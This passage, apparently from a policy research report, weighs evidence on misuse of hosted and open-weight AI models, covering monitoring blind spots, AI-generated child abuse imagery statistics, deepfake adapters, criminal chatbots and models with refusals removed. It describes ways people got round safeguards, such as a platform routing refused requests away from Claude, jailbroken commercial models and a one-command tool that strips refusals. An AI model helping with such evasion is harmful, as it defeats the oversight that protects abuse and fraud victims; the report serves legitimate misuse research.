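Most companies that offer such a service have a reason to block harmful training data. A developer with a strict filter would mostly see the data that people can get past it. Casper and colleagues expect a developer preparing for open release to leave the data unrestricted, and they add that malicious customers would then have little or no incentive to disguise harmful data.

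That argument is right about filters but underestimates how much reason users would still have to disguise their data. A fraudster whose data gets through may still fear being banned or reported to the police, and so would have good reason to hide what the data is for. To remove that fear, the developer would have to promise not to act on what it saw, which would be hard to defend if it then watched someone prepare to defraud pensioners.

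Thinking Machines is more cautious. It notes that fine-tuning lets people do more harm than prompting alone, and counts the provider's guardrails among the advantages of hosting. The two positions conflict because each guardrail that makes the hosted stage safer also makes the misuse seen there less representative of misuse after open release.

A developer could compromise by accepting almost any training data but keeping the altered model on its servers, checking a sample of its answers and blocking the most dangerous ones. The developer would learn what people want to build without letting them use all of it. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Thinking Machines reports results from a stage run this way, so nobody has shown how many malicious customers it would attract.

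### Whether the evidence carries over to open weights

People who know that a company logs their prompts may take their worst plans elsewhere. If they do, estimates based on those logs will understate how badly people would misuse the same model once they could run it privately.

OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. OpenAI learned this only because the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports. The reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff, who also ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on their own computers.

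Anthropic found a more systematic case in a platform for life scientists, many of them virologists. Its developers built it to send requests to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them, and they wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. The platform also used a service under which Anthropic kept no record of the content. Hosting a model therefore doesn't guarantee that its developer can see what users do, and in this case the requests that most needed attention were sent elsewhere.

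On the other hand, many serious offenders clearly tolerate monitoring. Anthropic's cases include an espionage operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The company also banned the operator of the virologists' platform, who returned within days. Criminals steal access keys or buy them from unauthorised resellers. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to have its own independent model, actually relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

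Criminals probably use hosted models because the best ones are better than anything they could download. That reason weakens as open models catch up, so what criminals use today is a poor guide to what they would use if equally good weights were available. It also suggests that they should be most likely to switch to downloaded models for requests that hosted models reliably refuse, since even a weaker model is more useful if it answers.

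An example with invented figures shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose a developer bans 800 malicious accounts, each offender has two accounts, the developer catches half of the offenders on its service, and half of all offenders never use the service. The banned accounts then belong to 400 people, which implies 800 offenders on the service and 1,600 overall. If each offender has ten accounts instead, the overall total is only 320. Ten accounts each is plausible, since Anthropic found networks that controlled thousands of accounts.

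A developer can predict the kinds of misuse more confidently than the amount. Refused requests are particularly useful for this because they show what people wanted before safeguards stopped them, and open release removes those safeguards. Some of the misuse OpenAI saw on its servers reappeared when people had model weights. A year after OpenAI reported racist role-play with GPT-3, 4chan users were building racist characters with the leaked LLaMA.

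## Misuse of weights after open release

After an open release, no company has logs of what people do with the model, so outsiders study public traces of misuse. They count altered models on sharing sites, read advertisements on criminal forums and examine illegal images that people report. They have found a great deal of misuse, especially of image generators, but they can rarely tell how many people were responsible, which model those people used or how much of the harm would have happened without it.

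### Images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. Its analysts examined a month of posts on one forum on the dark web, which requires special software to reach, for the IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). They found 20,254 AI-generated images and set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal. Twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours on the other 11,108, about 28 seconds each, and judged 2,978 criminal under UK law.

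These images are direct evidence of what people chose to make, but they came from a forum devoted to abuse material, so nobody can extrapolate the result to the whole internet.

The IWF's yearly figures have a broader scope. The table takes its 2023 figures from the IWF's *AI generated child sexual abuse* and its 2024 and 2025 figures from *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. One report can contain many images.

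| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-generated abuse material | 42 | 193 | 491 |
| Images and videos | Not given | About 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Videos only | Not given | 13 | 3,443 |

The number of AI-generated child sexual abuse videos recorded by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year, while the total amount of AI-generated abuse material rose by only about a seventh. If that total includes the videos, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. IWF's analysts say that offenders started using several open video models as soon as they came out in 2025, and may have switched from images to video.

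The IWF warns that its totals also depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases* covers a six-month period in which members of the public made 78% of the reports and 99% of the material was on the open web. The yearly figures are therefore good evidence that offenders adopt new abilities quickly, but weaker evidence of how fast the abuse is growing.

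The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models the "tool of choice" of offenders who generate child sexual abuse imagery, because people can run these models offline with no moderation. On some dark-web forums, members advise one another against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear that a company could trace them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use hosted models for this purpose. A hosted developer's logs would therefore probably miss many of the most committed of these offenders.

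The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that altered open models are the most common tools for making this material. Casper and colleagues agree, but this is not independent confirmation, because they cite IWF's work and the two groups share members.

IWF cannot see much of the activity because it takes place on private devices and encrypted networks. One forum its analysts examined in December 2025 offered 202 custom models, and IWF thinks far more are in circulation than monitoring can reveal. Image files sometimes contain data identifying the model and software used to make them, but offenders can remove it, so any count of images by model would be incomplete.

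*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, the first widely used open image model of its quality, in August 2022 after a beta test that reportedly included no red-teaming for sexual images of real people. The training data included a substantial amount of pornography and some child abuse material. Researchers with early access would have had a clear warning of the danger if they had inspected the data or asked the model for adult sexual images.

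Testing directly whether a model can produce abuse material is harder, because making such material is a crime in the UK even when the image is wholly synthetic. The British government has moved to let authorised bodies such as the IWF run these tests. An ordinary university laboratory would still have to rely on indirect evidence, which would not show how many people wanted such images.

### Models made to imitate real people

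A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image of an identifiable person. Many people make deepfakes with adapters, small files that teach an existing image model one person's appearance. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the publicly downloadable models that creators had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and they had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022.

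They also checked 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, leaving out those with very few downloads. Flux is a newer open model family from Black Forest Labs. About 2,000 of these models imitated real people, 96% of them women. Some "Celebrity" models on Civitai depicted people who weren't famous, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

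It is harder to tell what people made with the models. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and inferred each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Creators tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.1% "nsfw", a common label for sexual content. Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, so creators have a reason to avoid explicit labels, and the tags probably understate sexual use.

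Downloads are also a poor measure of harm. The "Celebrity" models averaged about 430 downloads each, but one download might lead to thousands of abusive images or none. Hawkins and colleagues concede that sharing sites can't provide figures on the images, because people generate them on their own computers. Upload counts are also a poor guide to how many people are involved. One account had posted 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one.

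A research team with Stable Diffusion's weights in early 2022 could perhaps have shown that the model could be fine-tuned to reproduce a particular person's face, but it would have struggled to foresee how easy this would become. Kamachee and colleagues recount that early misuse mostly targeted celebrities. In September 2022, a month after the release, other researchers published DreamBooth, a technique that needed only a few photographs of a person. Hobbyists then built simple interfaces and shared their models, and private individuals became targets. Reports involving generative AI to the main US child protection hotline rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, although these include other kinds of exploitation, such as grooming guides.

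By 2025, anyone could have predicted much the same for video models from the history of image models. Kamachee and colleagues compared how often ten popular open video models appeared in sexual and ordinary content on Reddit and Civitai, and found that four appeared disproportionately in sexual content. None of the ten developers had reported a staged release or a test of what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning. A research-only stage would have helped these developers find their models' ability to produce sexual content, but they could have learned about the likely scale of misuse from what had happened to Stable Diffusion.

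### Criminal chatbots in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of language model misuse, searched nine criminal marketplaces and forums for services built on these models, using listings from November 2022 to October 2023. It found 14 services, which advertised help with malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites. It also found 198 projects with similar abilities on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where people can build chatbots from existing models.

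To identify the model behind each service, the researchers bought working copies or got them as free samples where they could. They read the source code, monitored network traffic and trained a classifier to recognise the style of different models. In three cases they paid and never received access, so a count of advertisements includes some scams aimed at other criminals.

Of the 198 projects, 174 ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and only two on a model derived from Meta's LLaMA. One of the 14 services used an altered version of Meta's open model Llama 2. Three other services ran on older OpenAI models with weaker safeguards and stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024.

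Open weights seem to have played a small part in this trade in the months after the LLaMA leak. The evidence is partial, because Poe and FlowGPT offered mostly hosted models and their users could choose only from what the platforms provided. A criminal who ran LLaMA privately would not have appeared in the data.

Quality may also explain the preference for hosted models. When the researchers compared the models with the weakest safeguards, the two from OpenAI wrote better malicious code and phishing material than the two open models. Meta's approved researchers could easily have found that LLaMA would write a phishing email. But to predict how many criminals would use LLaMA, they would have needed to know how good the alternatives were and how easily criminals could jailbreak them.

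### Language models with their refusals removed

Open language models have improved a great deal since then, and the supply of versions that don't refuse requests has grown. Two teams have counted these versions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on *Malla*, did so in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, and 10a Labs did so in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

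| | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Traced how models and datasets on Hugging Face descend from one another | Searched Hugging Face for telltale terms, then had GPT-5 sort the results |
| Models found | 11,598 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies |
| Applications found | 52 websites and 229 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 1,643 projects on GitHub |

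The two totals are similar but cover different sets of models. 10a Labs counted models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, along with copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also counted models that never had safeguards. The most popular of these, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral AI published for others to build on. Most people who downloaded it probably had no harmful purpose.

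10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their creators had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of the total. Few of the projects seem to have attracted much interest, since they averaged seven GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks) each, or about 11,600 in total. The number of malicious projects may not reflect the harm they cause, because some may never be used and successful ones may never appear on a public site.

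The supply of altered models is a poor guide to their use. In November 2025 a new tool made it possible to remove refusals with a single command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. New applications had begun to increase months earlier, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. 10a Labs links the increase in applications to software that made models easier to install and run. The timing fits, though many other things changed in the same period.

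Removing the models from one site would achieve little because the repackaged copies are spread across many accounts and at least two sites, although three accounts had produced 52% of them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also found that a third of the models it identified had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms.

On three underground forums, the same researchers found 32 listings involving such models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the paid criminal chatbots of 2023. This suggests that some forum members are moving towards open weights, but 32 listings are too few to measure the shift.

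Neither team traced an altered language model to a particular victim. To do so, investigators would need evidence from the crime itself, such as a seized computer or malware with the model's name in its code. They can also scan the internet for unprotected servers running open models, but this would mostly find careless operators, many of them innocent. If someone generated phishing text offline and pasted it into an email, the email would normally contain no trace of the model.

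Casper and colleagues describe techniques that could help, including ways to identify which models an altered model was built from. This requires the altered model's weights, which an investigator with only the email doesn't have. Some other methods mark text as the model generates it, but anyone running a private copy can switch the marking off.

Vetted researchers could have discovered in advance that refusals are easy to remove, and many did, but one model's weights could not have shown them that hundreds of strangers would repackage it and build applications on it. A developer releasing a model today can still expect such reuse, because it has happened to nearly every popular open model family.

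### Forecasts after the LLaMA leak

In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in March 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University tried to predict misuse without testing the weights. They argued that the leak might not bring the surge in scams and disinformation that many experts feared. Slightly weaker open models had been available for years, and they knew of no documented malicious use of those models outside a research study. They doubted that people were failing to report it, because plenty of other misuse had come to light, such as students cheating on homework and a science fiction magazine receiving large numbers of machine-written stories.

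Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that models made writing easier when writing wasn't the main obstacle for propagandists or spammers. Propagandists could already write lies easily. A spammer's hardest task is to find the few people who will fall for a scam, and some spammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible reply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that they could be wrong. As a test, they proposed that people reconsider the risk if there were still no reports of malicious misuse over the next few months.

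Soon after ChatGPT's launch, an essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, warned that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". The security expert Bruce Schneier was more cautious in *Political Disinformation and AI*, calling the technology uniquely suited to modern propaganda but adding that nobody yet knew how effective it would be.

Reports of malicious use of LLaMA appeared within weeks, including racist abuse on 4chan, but no wave of disinformation seems to have followed. *Malla* found only two projects built on LLaMA by September 2023, and the US senators who criticised Meta that June had found no serious crime.

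A lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that little occurred, however, because nothing in a false post identifies the model that wrote it. Developers' threat reports describe influence operations that relied mostly on hosted models, but those are the operations developers can see. Narayanan and Kapoor called on social media companies to measure how much machine-written misinformation was on their platforms. Without such figures, their own test could detect only misuse that somebody happened to notice.

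On balance, Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning has held up better than the prediction of a tidal wave, at least for the leak. OpenAI later had the impression that the reach of AI-written posts depended more on who posted them than on the text, which fits the argument that writing was not the hard part. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggested that personalised conversation would probably be a greater threat than easily produced text. The network of fake dating apps that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 is a good example, although it used a hosted model.

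The same argument would have failed for images. Before 2022, making a convincing fake photograph of a particular person took skill and time, which probably held many people back. Open image models removed that obstacle, and abuse grew quickly.

Vetted researchers could use this difference to improve their forecasts. They can measure which steps of a crime a model makes easier, then ask fraud investigators or child protection workers whether those steps were holding offenders back. A team might have correctly measured how persuasive LLaMA's articles were and still greatly overestimated how much people would use that ability.

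### What would have happened without the release

Measuring the marginal risk of a model's release requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, even when records of misuse are perfect. In an invented example, investigators trace 10,000 successful scams to a new open model, but 9,000 of those scams would have succeeded just as well with an older one. The release therefore added 1,000 scams.

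Kapoor and colleagues set out a method in 2024 for assessing whether open models add to harm from misuse. The analyst first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how. The analyst then works out how much of the harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences work, before looking for evidence that open models add to it. Finally, the analyst asks how easily defenders could respond to any new risk and states the assumptions behind the answer.

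Different versions of the same model allow a rough comparison. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1 on largely unfiltered data and removed adult images from the data for version 2, released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues report that Civitai listed 37,075 sexual models based on version 1 and only 186 based on version 2. These counts alone suggest that filtering the data almost eliminated sexual use.

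But version 2 was also unpopular for ordinary purposes. Kamachee and colleagues' ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual models based on version 1 and about 930 based on version 2. The sexual share fell from about 33% to 17%, a much smaller drop than the one in the number of sexual models. Filtering may have caused some of this unpopularity, since users complained that version 2 was bad at sexual content, but they also complained about its pictures of celebrities and imitations of artists.

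Stability AI seems to have resumed training on sexual images for its next major version, SDXL, and the sexual share rose to about 41%. People made 19,015 sexual models from SDXL even though version 1 was still available, so they evidently saw some advantage in the newer model. This counts against what Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that a developer's safeguards are pointless once someone else has released a model without them. The figures can't show how many users would otherwise have made similar images with version 1.

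Hawkins and colleagues saw a jump in new "Celebrity" models on Civitai in August 2024, the month Flux was released, and by December, 44% of new Flux adapters there imitated real people. The timing suggests that Flux increased the supply of deepfake models, but uploads had been rising since 2022, and some creators had presumably just switched from Stable Diffusion. To separate new supply from switching, a researcher could check whether the accounts posting Flux models had posted Stable Diffusion ones before, and whether their total output rose.

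OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a hosted model four months before Stable Diffusion, with filters on its training data, prompts and images. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it for sexual images of particular people. xAI's Grok, also hosted, had weaker controls, and in late December 2025 people used its image-editing feature to produce up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

When a hosted service is that permissive, an open model may add little for someone who wants to humiliate a classmate and doesn't care about being traced. It adds much more for the offenders in IWF's reports, who avoid hosted models because a company might identify them. The marginal risk of the same weights can therefore differ by kind of threat actor, so a developer comparing its model with existing alternatives should count only those the actor in question would be willing to use.
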